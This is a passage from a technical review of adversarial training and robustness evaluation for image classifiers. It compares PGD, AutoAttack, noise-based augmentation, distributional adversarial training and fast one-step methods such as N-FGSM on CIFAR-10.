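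The steady loss of accuracy between 7 and 100 steps isn't on the list. It means the attack had not converged, so 40.8% is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a longer attack would probably give a lower figure. Athalye and colleagues ran their attacks until they converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps.

The spread between networks is also ambiguous. The five networks had almost the same clean accuracy, but the reported standard deviation of their accuracy was 11.2 points under 100-step PGD, compared with 2.2 under transferred attacks. The networks may differ in robustness or in how well their gradients guide PGD. Also, in seven of the nine distinct CIFAR-10 results published, the best network's accuracy equals the average plus the standard deviation to the last digit. That would be a strange coincidence, so one of the two columns may be mislabeled.

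Finding none of the five signs would not have settled the matter either, because Athalye and colleagues caution that the signs may not cover every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had still begun to treat them as a sufficient test. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes a further sign, a large difference between reasonable one-step attacks.

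### Stronger attacks

The simplest way to improve PGD is to use more steps and more random restarts. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that 1,000 restarts lowered the accuracy of its adversarially trained networks only marginally, as one would hope. But extra steps don't help if the problem is the loss. Across 43 networks, Croce and Hein found an average robust accuracy of 54.8% under the best version of PGD they tried with cross-entropy loss. Choosing the step size automatically lowered this to 54.0%, and changing the loss as well lowered it to 48.5%.

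Their replacement is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Multiplying all the scores by a constant changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so an overconfident network gains nothing.

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, with settings that stay the same for every classifier:

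- **APGD with cross-entropy** is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress stalls, and then restarts from the best point so far.
- **APGD with a targeted DLR loss** aims in turn at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, also for nine target classes.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients and gets 5,000 tries per image.

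The first three attacks run for 100 steps each. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail on it, which matters because different attacks often succeed on different images.

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of the 49 deterministic networks that Croce and Hein tested. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. Results varied most between attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, which had 89.5% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy, 35.8% under Square Attack and 0% under the DLR loss. Square Attack exposed the masking here but still overestimated the network's robustness.

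No one appears to have published a replication of the fixed-copy result or tested those networks with AutoAttack, but AutoAttack results exist for several of the defences that Chernyak and colleagues used for comparison. The PGD figures in the table are the ones Chernyak and colleagues quote. The AutoAttack figure for ME-Net, a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs them, comes from Croce and Hein. It is for a similar version of the defence, for which the original paper had claimed 52.8%. The other AutoAttack figures come from the public leaderboard RobustBench.

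| Defence (CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255) | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 45.8% | 45.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 55.4% | 55.1% | 53.1% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 63.1% | 62.1% | 59.5% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 61.6% | 55.9% | 26.3% |
| Ten fixed noisy copies, average | 46.4% | 40.8% | not tested |

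The first three lost a point or less between 20 and 100 steps of PGD, and AutoAttack lowered their accuracy by only another one to three points. ME-Net lost 5.7 points over the same range of steps, as did the networks trained on fixed copies, and ME-Net's accuracy under AutoAttack is about half the claimed figure. The matching drops may be misleading because ME-Net is random at test time and those networks are not, but they are a good reason not to trust the 40.8%.

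### Noise at test time

Many defences add noise to the image when the classifier is in use, which differs from training on noise. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared several of these defences. They attacked undefended networks until accuracy was 0%. Perturbing the attacked images again before classifying them brought accuracy back to about 85% on CIFAR-10. Uniform noise, Gaussian noise and several kinds of image compression worked about equally well when the perturbations had the same Euclidean length, so the size of the perturbation again mattered more than its distribution.

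The recovery depends on an attacker who doesn't expect the defence. Dziedzic and Krishnan also computed an attack assuming that the defender would add Laplace noise, which has a sharply peaked distribution with long tails. Although the attacker adapted only once, accuracy under this attack was just 23.8% when the defender actually added Gaussian noise and 39.2% when the defender added uniform noise. With unlimited adaptation, accuracy fell to zero.

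Networks that were also trained with the noise were more robust, especially when it was added before every layer and not just to the image. Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise again gave similar robustness. Averaging the gradient over several noise draws lowered accuracy by about ten points compared with standard PGD, so part of the measured robustness came from gradient masking. Dziedzic and Krishnan didn't use AutoAttack, so the remaining robustness may also be overestimated.

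### Robust accuracy today

RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under the strongest known attack, which is not always AutoAttack. In April 2026, the top network for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 73.7% and a clean accuracy of 93.7%. That network, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), combined adversarial training with 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June. The 2024 paper also estimates that people correctly label only about 90% of the attacked images, because the perturbation changes the rest so much that their original labels no longer fit. In *VanillaBench* (2026), robust CIFAR-10 networks were 4.8 to 7.8 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same architecture.

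An ordinary Wide-ResNet of the size that Chernyak and colleagues used scores 0.0% on RobustBench. For networks trained with augmentation but no attacks, the most direct figures come from a student project, Kuiper's *Evaluating Auxiliary Frequency-basis Augmentation under adversarial attacks* (2024). He tested six CIFAR-10 networks, three of them trained on images with added wave patterns of random frequency and direction. All six scored between 0.00% and 0.46% under AutoAttack. The wave patterns are not independent noise, but these scores are consistent with the near-zero accuracy under 100-step PGD of networks trained with fresh uniform noise. A true robust accuracy of 40% for networks trained on fixed noisy copies would be a remarkable exception to these results.

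In Kuiper's results, accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of attack. Under Square Attack alone, adding the wave patterns to otherwise plain training raised accuracy from 59.2% to 76.9%. Under the full AutoAttack, the same two networks scored 0.00% and 0.27%.

### Evaluating a comparison of noise distributions

A study that compares uniform with histogram-matched noise should use at least AutoAttack, as Croce and Hein recommend for any new defence. PGD alone can greatly overestimate robustness, even for networks trained on attacks. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one method that trains on attacks scored 51.3% under 50-step PGD but 42.4% under AutoAttack. If one kind of noise produced more confident networks than the other, PGD with cross-entropy could rank the two in the wrong order.

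The study should give every network the same number of training updates and compare average accuracy across runs. Picking the best of five runs by accuracy on the attacked test images, as Chernyak and colleagues did for their main comparison, favours the method whose results vary most between runs. The study should also run the same attacks on an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. The ordinary network should score close to zero at 8/255, and the adversarially trained one should score near its published figure. If either doesn't, the attack code probably contains an error.

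Kuiper's gap of 0.27 points at 8/255 is 27 images out of 10,000, too few to conclude much about a training method, so the results at smaller values of ε matter more. They also show whether accuracy falls smoothly as ε grows. Raising ε until accuracy reaches zero tests for gradient masking with little compute.

Measuring accuracy in Gaussian noise, a popular check, cannot show whether a network trained on noise resists attacks, because the network will pass either way. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) proposes this check for defences and found that several published defences did not improve accuracy in Gaussian noise.

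Even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. *MeanSparse* (2024) adds a step to an adversarially trained network that removes small variations in its internal features. The modified network's accuracy was 75.3% under AutoAttack, which would have ranked it first on RobustBench, but 73.1% under an attack adapted to the added step. Networks that differ only in their training noise have no such step, so AutoAttack should be more reliable for them. If Square Attack beats the gradient attacks on any of them, the next thing to try is an attack designed for that network.

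## Sampling perturbations that keep the attack's structure

Histogram-matched noise does not preserve how the pixels in an attack's perturbation vary together, or how the perturbation depends on the image and network it was made for. Several training methods preserve one or both of these properties. Robust accuracy depends far more on matching the perturbation to the image and the current network than on any other feature of the distribution.

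### Noise with the attack's spectrum

The mildest way to add structure is to copy the attack's frequency content. The Fourier transform expresses an image or perturbation as a sum of waves of different widths and directions. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its crests fall. The amplitudes make up the amplitude spectrum, and the phases make up the phase spectrum.

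Noise with random phases and the same average squared Fourier amplitudes as an attack's perturbations would reproduce how strongly two pixels a given distance apart tend to change together. Its direction would still be random, but it would contain only the frequencies that the attack uses.

In the linear model, if the gradient lies entirely within a share f of the waves, confining noise of the usual length to those waves multiplies the typical change in loss by 1/√f. When f is one quarter, the change doubles, which is slightly better than the factor of 1.73 from the best possible histogram. Taking the signs from the gradient gives a factor of about 44 when the gradient entries are normally distributed. To match that, the noise would have to be confined to fewer than two of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

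### Swapping amplitude and phase

Tan, Kawamoto and Kera (2023), in *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness*, propose a related method called Adversarial Amplitude Swap. It works on the spectra of whole images rather than of perturbations. The method attacks an image x to get x′, transforms both, and exchanges their amplitudes:

amplitude image = F⁻¹( A(x′) · exp(i·P(x)) )

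phase image = F⁻¹( A(x) · exp(i·P(x′)) )

Here A and P are the amplitude and phase spectra, and F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform. The amplitude image takes only its amplitudes from the attack, and the phase image takes only its phases.

The whole attack is stronger than either half. On a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, the error rate was 5.2% on clean images, 99.9% on PGD images, 76.4% on phase images and 37.8% on amplitude images. The error rates followed the same order on two other networks.

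The gap in harm between amplitude and phase images may depend on how strong the attack is relative to the image at each frequency. Where the attack is weak compared with the image, amplitude and phase should each carry about half of the perturbation's squared length, so the two kinds of image should be about equally harmful. Where the attack is stronger than the image, the amplitude image keeps the strength of the attack's wave but places its crests where the clean image had them, at positions unrelated to the attack. The phase image keeps the position of the attack's wave but loses most of its strength. Natural images have little content at their highest frequencies, so the attack may often be stronger than the image there. If so, amplitude images, like histogram-matched noise, fail because their perturbations have the right size but the wrong direction.

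Training on these images nevertheless appeared to work well. Tan and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and tested them with FGSM and 20-step PGD.

| Training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD images | 82.8% | 60.0% | 44.4% |
| Amplitude images | 89.1% | 74.6% | 50.1% |
| Phase images | 87.4% | 72.0% | 46.3% |
| Clean and PGD images | 84.7% | 61.4% | 54.3% |
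| Clean and amplitude images | 89.3% | 74.3% | 60.4% |
| Clean and phase images | 86.9% | 70.5% | 56.8% |

The method runs PGD against the current network at every update and only then swaps the spectra, so its results do not show that a fixed amplitude distribution can replace an attack. A control in the same paper comes closer to a fixed distribution, and it found that varying the amplitudes without an attack did not improve robustness. When each training image took its amplitudes from another randomly chosen training image, accuracy was 92.7% on clean test images but 0.2% under PGD.

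The size of the gain is also doubtful. The baseline of 44.4% is low for PGD training, which reaches about 50% under the same kind of attack in other papers. Tan and colleagues report that their baseline stopped gaining robustness after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, while the networks trained on amplitude images kept improving, so much of the difference may come from avoiding this overfitting. On CIFAR-100, amplitude images raised accuracy under PGD only from 20.8% to 21.1%. The 60.4% in the table would beat the 55.4% that TRADES scored under 20-step PGD, and the network would also have much higher clean accuracy. That would be remarkable for a weaker training attack, so the result needs to be tested with AutoAttack.

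### Attack examples computed once

Stored adversarial examples keep the full structure of the attack's perturbations, but those perturbations are not computed on the network being trained. *Towards Efficient Data-Centric Robust Machine Learning with Noise-based Augmentation* describes an entry to a 2022 contest in which teams could design the training images but not change the networks or the loss. The team trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 images, used it to compute FGSM or PGD examples, and trained the contest's networks on those examples. In the main comparison, each training set had 50,000 images, all altered by the same method.

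The contest's test images were also fixed in advance. They included clean images, corrupted images of 18 kinds, and adversarial images generated using a group of other models. The table gives accuracy for the smaller of the two networks, a PreActResNet-18.

| Training images | Clean test images | Corrupted | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2% | 63.5% | 37.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.9% | 69.7% | 64.3% |
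| Random black and white pixels | 96.4% | 71.6% | 54.1% |
| Stored FGSM, ε = 8/255 | 38.9% | 23.5% | 27.6% |
| Stored PGD, ε = 8/255 | 73.0% | 44.1% | 78.6% |
| Stored PGD, ε = 16/255 | 45.8% | 38.2% | 69.2% |

The 99.2% accuracy on clean images is suspiciously high, since ordinary networks usually score about 95% on CIFAR-10. The differences between rows are therefore more useful than the absolute accuracies.

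Training on stored PGD examples gave 14 points higher accuracy on adversarial images than training with Gaussian noise. The Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of about 18 brightness steps, while no PGD change exceeded 8, so larger perturbations can't explain the advantage. The structure of the attack did help here, but only against perturbations of the same origin. Both the training examples and the test images came from attacks on other networks, and the test included no attacks on the trained network itself.

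Training on FGSM images that had changed by only 8 brightness steps lowered accuracy on clean images to 38.9%, although noise more than twice as long lowered it only to 93.9%. The paper suggests that one-step examples lose more of the clean image's features. That seems unlikely to fully explain the drop, given how much the network trained on noise could still learn. Label leaking, which Kurakin and colleagues found in training with FGSM, is a more plausible explanation, because a network that reads the label from the perturbation has little information to use when the perturbation is absent. The PGD examples may leak a little as well, since the PreActResNet-18 trained on them was more accurate on adversarial images than on clean ones. The larger WideResNet was too at ε = 12/255 and 16/255, but not at 8/255.

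Perturbation length doesn't explain the difference between FGSM and PGD either. The team ran PGD for 20 steps of ε/20, small enough to leave many pixels short of the bound. In the one-pixel model with p = 0.7, PGD at 16/255 has a root-mean-square change of about 7 brightness steps, close to FGSM's 8. Yet PGD gave 69.2% on adversarial images, while FGSM gave 27.6%.

The best training set in the study contained 30,000 PGD examples at 8/255, 10,000 images with Gaussian noise, and 10,000 with black and white pixels. The entry came eighth out of 3,691 teams. Stored examples are therefore a reasonable choice for resisting a fixed collection of altered images, and they take little compute.

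### Why stored examples go stale

An attacker who can use the trained network's gradients is not limited to a fixed collection. In the linear model, a stored FGSM perturbation has the signs of an old gradient. If the new gradient has entries of equal size and agrees with the old one in sign at a share q of the pixels, the stored perturbation raises the new network's loss by

(2q − 1) · ε‖g‖₁

where g is the new gradient. At q = 1 it is as strong as a fresh attack. At q = ½ it has no effect.

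Training can lower the loss on the stored examples in two ways. The network can shrink ‖g‖₁, which also weakens a fresh attack, or it can change the signs in g until q falls to one half, which leaves a fresh attack as strong as before. Nothing in the training data favours the first way, because each stored example covers only one direction out of 3,072 and the network only has to become insensitive to that direction. Adversarial training prevents the second by recomputing the perturbation at every update, which returns q to 1.

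An old perturbation is in effect a transferred attack, and transferred attacks can be much weaker than direct ones. The defended CIFAR-10 network in *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (Baytaş and Deb, 2021) had 71.8% accuracy under a 100-step version of the C&W attack computed on an ordinary network, but only 27.5% when the same attack was computed on the defended network itself.

### A distribution for each image

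Adversarial Distributional Training, by Dong and colleagues, keeps the link to both the image and the current network, but replaces the single attack point with a distribution. Its objective is

minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over p of ( E over δ drawn from p of L(θ, x + δ, y) + κ · H(p) ) ]

where p is a distribution on the epsilon ball, chosen separately for each image, and H(p) = −E[log p(δ)] is its entropy, a measure of spread. The constant κ sets how much the spread counts.

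Without the entropy term, the p with the highest expected loss would put all its probability on the single worst perturbation, and the method would become ordinary adversarial training. Any positive κ prevents this, because the entropy of a single point is minus infinity.

If p can take any form, the best choice has a standard formula:

p*(δ) ∝ exp( L(θ, x + δ, y) / κ )

The parameter κ moves the distribution p* between the full attack and uniform noise. As κ approaches zero, p* concentrates on the perturbation with the highest loss. As κ grows, the loss affects p* less, and p* approaches uniform noise on the ball.

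For a linear loss, p* treats every pixel independently, with a density at pixel j proportional to exp(gⱼδⱼ/κ) on [−ε, ε]. Each density rises towards the end of the range that increases the loss. If half the gradient entries are positive, pooling the pixels gives a symmetric histogram that is low in the middle and high at both ends, much like PGD's. Histogram-matched noise would reproduce that shape exactly but lose the attack, because it gives every pixel the same distribution regardless of the sign of its gradient. Drawing pixels independently is harmless here, since p* does the same.

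### How the distributions are learned

The simplest version of the method uses independent pixels as well. For each image, it draws

δ = ε · tanh(μ + σ · r)

where r is a list of d standard normal numbers and tanh squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1. The lists μ and σ hold a centre and a width for every pixel. Because δ is a smooth function of μ and σ once r is fixed, the gradient of the loss can pass through the sample to both lists. The method takes seven gradient steps on μ and σ, averaging over five draws of r at each step, then draws perturbations from the result and updates the classifier. This makes training about five times as slow as with PGD.

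Two faster versions train a second network, a generator, to produce the distributions. One generator outputs μ and σ. The other takes 64 random numbers as an extra input and outputs a perturbation directly, so the pixels can vary together in any way the generator can express. The resulting distribution has no formula for its density, so Dong and colleagues maximise a lower bound on its entropy instead. Both generators receive the image and the classifier's current loss gradients at the clean image and at its FGSM example, because earlier work had found that images alone gave poor results. Both versions train nearly twice as fast as PGD training.

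The samples were as strong as PGD. A PGD-trained network had an accuracy of 50.03% under 20-step PGD and 49.97% under samples from the simplest version. This strength is surprising given the published entropy weight of κ = 0.01. The paper's formula sums the entropy over all 3,072 pixels, which in the linear model would far outweigh the loss. For an attack that could raise the loss by 2, the average pixel change would be only 2% of ε in the harmful direction, and the samples would be almost uniform noise. Perhaps the code averages the entropy over pixels, which would reduce its weight by a factor of 3,072.

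Dong and colleagues also measured the spread of the samples on an ordinary network. Two samples for the same image were 1.95 apart on average in the Euclidean norm, compared with 1.56 for two runs of PGD. Two draws of uniform noise would be 1.42 apart, and two of random-sign noise 2.46. If almost all the values were at ±ε, two PGD results would agree in sign at about 80% of pixels and two learned samples at about 69%. The learned distributions are therefore wider than PGD's but still far from random signs.

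### Robust accuracy compared with PGD training

The comparison used CIFAR-10, a Wide-ResNet and ε = 8/255. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all six attacks.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | All six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.9% | 50.0% | 49.4% | 48.3% |
| Learned μ and σ | 86.9% | 52.2% | 51.7% | 50.6% |
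| Generator, independent pixels | 87.8% | 52.0% | 51.3% | 50.0% |
| Generator, pixels can vary together | 88.0% | 52.3% | 51.2% | 49.8% |

Learning a distribution added 1.5 to 2.3 points. The largest gains on other datasets were similar, at 2.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.2 on SVHN. An attack that estimates gradients only from the network's outputs was weaker than the direct attacks on all of these networks, and they also did better against it than the PGD-trained network. This is evidence against gradient masking. However, Dong and colleagues didn't use AutoAttack, and they give one result per method, so it is hard to tell how much of a two-point gain is chance.

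The third and fourth rows show a difference of only 0.2 points between independent and correlated pixels, in favour of independent ones. Correlations between pixels therefore seem to matter little once the distribution depends on the image and the network.

Early stopping, better weight decay and a somewhat larger network improved robustness more than the distributions had. With these changes, PGD training reached 54.2% accuracy under 100-step PGD, and the gain from the three distributional versions shrank to between 0.2 and 0.8 points.

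Dong and colleagues also trained a generator of the same design to output one perturbation per image instead of a distribution, following an earlier method called L2L. The classifier scored 47.1% under 100-step PGD, about four points below the distributional versions. This gap may not show the value of a distribution, because they could not reproduce L2L's published results. Baytaş and Deb quote 52.1% for L2L from the original study, which would remove the advantage.

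### A generator that never sees the image

Robustness-via-Synthesis uses a generator that turns 640 random numbers into a perturbation, clipped to the epsilon ball, without receiving the image, the label or any gradient. Like the learned noise of Rusak and colleagues, the distribution adapts to the classifier but not to the image. Its perturbations can also have structure that spans the whole image, which that noise cannot.

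The generator still depends on the current network, because Baytaş and Deb adjust its weights at every update by passing the loss gradient back through the classifier. They train it to maximise the optimal transport distance between the features of clean and perturbed images in the classifier's last hidden layer. This distance is the lowest total cost of moving one batch of feature vectors onto the other. The classifier then trains on the perturbed images, with the same distance added to its loss as a penalty.

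Baytaş and Deb first considered a tanh output, but found that it drove most of the pixel values to exactly −1 or 1. They chose clipping instead to keep the perturbations diverse. A generator that searches for harmful perturbations apparently also tends towards the corners of the cube.

On CIFAR-10 the results look impressive under short attacks and poor under long ones.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | C&W, 100 steps |
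|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.3% | 49.7% | 45.9% | 45.3% | 46.5% |
| Robustness-via-Synthesis | 94.2% | 69.0% | 57.5% | 48.6% | 27.5% |

The PGD-trained network lost about four points between 7 and 100 steps, and the other network lost 20. The attack on that network had clearly not converged, so even 27.5% is only an upper bound. Under the 100-step C&W attack, the method scored higher on CIFAR-100 (38.3%) than on CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-100 is harder and clean accuracy there was 18 points lower. At least one of these two scores is probably too high.

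An earlier method, feature scattering, uses the same transport distance to compute its training perturbations. Dong and colleagues found that a network trained with it scored 68.8% under 100-step PGD but 37.5% under an attack aimed at the network's internal features.

The ablations suggest that the generated perturbations account for only part of the robustness. Without the distance penalty in the classifier's loss, accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 57.5% to 24.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 60.5% to 6.7% on SVHN. When the penalty was kept but the generator maximised cross-entropy instead, accuracy was 52.0% on CIFAR-10 and 29.3% on SVHN. Baytaş and Deb didn't test the penalty with plain uniform noise, which would have shown what the generator adds.

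The 24.6% figure comes closest to testing the adaptive distribution alone. Chernyak and colleagues measured 8.2% for fresh uniform noise under 20-step PGD, also with a Wide-ResNet. Structure that depends on the network but not on the image may therefore help, though the training details differ and a longer attack would probably lower both figures.

### Evolving distributions around an attack

Dong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Perturbations*, start from PGD and add variation around its result. In the paper's current version, training runs PGD against the current network and records the attacked image's features at a middle layer. It then makes eight altered copies of those features by changing the mean and spread of each channel (one of the layer's feature maps). It ranks the copies by how far they move the network's prediction from its prediction for a slightly easier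 version of the clean image. It uses the top two copies in the training loss and the top four to adjust the distribution from which it draws the next copies.

Between epochs, the method stores the parameters of this search for each image but no old examples. It draws new candidates and scores them with the current network, so the stored information can't become outdated the way a stored perturbation does. However, the method perturbs features instead of pixels, and the paper notes that the altered features may not correspond to any image inside the epsilon ball.

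The method beat every other in the paper's comparison, which used AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the full method scored 52.0% against the attack, compared with 48.9% for TRADES, and its clean accuracy was 86.8%, compared with 82.5%. The evolving distribution alone accounted for 1.6 of the 3.1 points gained against the attack. The rest came with two additions, one that changes the clean reference in the loss and one that matches gradients between clean and attacked images.

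The full method produced smaller gains on larger networks trained with a lot of synthetic data, raising AutoAttack accuracy from 63.4% to 64.3% on a WRN-28-10 and from 65.5% to 66.3% on a WRN-70-16.

### Shape or gradients

Two experiments by Dong, Yu and colleagues help separate the benefit of spreading out the perturbations from the benefit of attacking the current network. In the first, they trained on several PGD results per image, each from a different random start. This samples more widely from the distribution that PGD produces for the image and network, and leaves the attack otherwise unchanged.

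| PGD starts per image | AutoAttack accuracy | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (TRADES) | 48.9% | 2.6 |
| 3 | 49.2% | 6.9 |
| 5 | 49.8% | 11.3 |
| 10 | 50.4% | 22.0 |
| 15 | 50.6% | 32.8 |
| 1, plus evolving features | 50.4% | 3.2 |

Using fifteen samples instead of one raised robust accuracy by 1.7 points, though the last five added almost nothing. Adversarial Distributional Training produced a similar gain of 1.5 to 2.3 points. The first sample adds far more, because ordinary training gives about zero robust accuracy at this ε. In both studies, therefore, at least 95% of the robust accuracy comes from attacking the current network, and the rest comes from the shape of the distribution around the attack.

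The second experiment replaced the evolving distribution with random feature statistics. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose as the distribution moved closer to the attack, from 43.3% with statistics drawn around zero to 45.6% around the clean image's values and 47.9% around the attacked image's values. The last result was still a point below TRADES, which uses the single attack point with no added variation. The comparison is not quite fair, because the random draws had a fixed variance of 1 and may have been too wide, whereas the evolving distribution takes its scale from the last steps of the PGD run.

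Adding spread to the perturbations also does not fix an attack that has stopped working. When Dong, Yu and colleagues combined their method with a one-step attack from a random start at ε = 10/255, robust accuracy was 0% both with and without the evolving distribution.

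## Uniform noise as the starting point of an attack

Most of the benefit of adversarial training comes from attacking the current network, so the version that needs the least computation would take a single gradient step per image. One-step training tends to fail, but random noise can prevent this even though it contains no information about the network.

### Catastrophic overfitting

A network trained on FGSM examples often becomes fairly robust at first, then suddenly loses all its robustness to PGD while its accuracy on FGSM examples rises sharply. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, its PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% and its FGSM accuracy rose from 43.5%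 to 86.7%.

FGSM relies on the gradient being roughly the same everywhere in the ball. To check this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a uniformly random point of the hypercube around it. This gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. After that, FGSM failed to find harmful perturbations, so training on its examples gave no protection against PGD. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that shortly before the collapse, the one-step attack lowers the loss on a few images instead of raising it, which is an early warning sign.

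Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, so it doesn't require a deep network. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

### A random start

Wong and colleagues found that FGSM training could work if the attack started from a random point. They draw η uniformly from [−ε, ε] at every pixel, then compute

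δ = clip( η + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)) )

with the same clipping as in PGD. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255 under 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

| Starting perturbation | Step size α | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (plain FGSM) | 8/255 | 0.0% |
| Left over from the previous batch | 8/255 | 42.4% |
| Uniform noise | 8/255 | 44.0% |
| Uniform noise | 10/255 | 46.1% |
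| Uniform noise | 16/255 | 0.0% |
| Seven-step PGD training | – | 50.7% |

Random-start training took about 12 minutes, compared with 69 for PGD training. Starting from a perturbation computed for an unrelated image worked almost as well as starting from uniform noise.

Wong and colleagues attribute the benefit of a random start to the variety it adds to the perturbations. Plain FGSM moves every pixel by exactly ±ε, so the network may become robust only to changes of that size. The failure at a step size of 16/255 fits this explanation, because that step equals 2ε and, after clipping, always ends at a corner of the hypercube.

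They also compared two kinds of starting noise on MNIST at ε = 0.3. With a full step of 0.3, uniform noise on [−0.3, 0.3] gave a robust accuracy of 86.2%, whereas random signs of size 0.15 gave 26.5%. The two kinds of noise have similar root-mean-square sizes (0.17 and 0.15), so the shape of the distribution may have mattered a lot. But the accuracy with random signs had a standard deviation of 32 points over ten runs, which suggests that only some of the runs collapsed.

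Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier (2020), in *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks*, also argue for variety. They start from the same uniform noise, take a full step of ε, and leave out the clipping, so the final perturbation can lie outside the ε-ball.

Neither method was reliable in tests by Schwinn and colleagues. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 4/255, networks trained with the unclipped attack had 64% accuracy under PGD but only 3% under SPSA, an attack that needs only the network's outputs. Networks trained with clipped random-start FGSM had 58% and 2%. These networks had learned to mask their gradients. To address this, Schwinn and colleagues added a layer that injects noise into the input, with a variance learned for each pixel. Networks trained with the unclipped attack then had at least 67% accuracy under both PGD and SPSA.

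### Variety or length

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the variety explanation by modifying ten-step PGD training. They moved every finished perturbation to a corner of the hypercube, which removed all values strictly between −ε and ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so interior values are unnecessary when the attack takes several steps. The result is weaker evidence for one-step attacks, because a network can more easily learn to defeat them without becoming robust.

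Their own explanation is that the random start makes the perturbation shorter. If the sign is independent of the noise, the mean squared change per pixel is

ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)

At the recommended step of 1.25ε, the root-mean-square change is 0.89ε, or about 7/255 when ε = 8/255. A shorter perturbation keeps the attack in a region where the loss is closer to linear. This was tested by training with plain FGSM, using a step of 7/255 and no randomness. With early stopping, robust accuracy was 45.4%, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for plain FGSM with the full step.

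*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes instead that the random start helps a network recover once a collapse has begun. In its experiments, random-start training still collapsed after about 15,000 batches. Plain FGSM training had several temporary collapses but stayed robust overall when a few batches of PGD training followed each collapse.

The random start alone does not prevent the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest workable ε on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255.

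GradAlign prevented the collapse by adding a penalty to the training loss when the gradients at the image and at a uniformly random nearby point differ in direction. It uses the uniform noise only to measure how linear the loss is, not in the training perturbation. Training with the penalty takes about three times as long as FGSM training.

### N-FGSM

de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, obtained similar robustness without the penalty. Their method, N-FGSM, treats the noise as data augmentation rather than as part of the attack, so the noise doesn't have to fit inside the epsilon ball. Each training update has four steps:

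1. Draw noise η uniformly from [−k, k] at every pixel, with k = 2ε by default.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the noisy image x + η.
3. Add ε times the sign of that gradient to the noisy image.
4. Update the network on the result, without clipping it back to the epsilon ball around x.

The unclipped method of Schwinn and colleagues is the same procedure with k = ε.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18, averaged over three runs. The last three columns show robust accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, for networks trained and tested at the same ε.

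| Training | Clean, ε = 8/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 12/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 86.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random-start FGSM | 84.1% | 46.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.9% | 48.1% | 34.5% | 26.6% |
| N-FGSM | 80.6% | 48.1% | 36.4% | 27.7% |
| Ten-step PGD | 80.7% | 51.3% | 39.9% | 32.2% |

N-FGSM comes within about three points of PGD training at 8/255 and five at 16/255. It scores 44.4% under AutoAttack at 8/255, so gradient masking doesn't explain the result. Each update takes two forward and backward passes, one for the attack and one for the weights, compared with eleven for ten-step PGD.

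### The histogram with and without clipping

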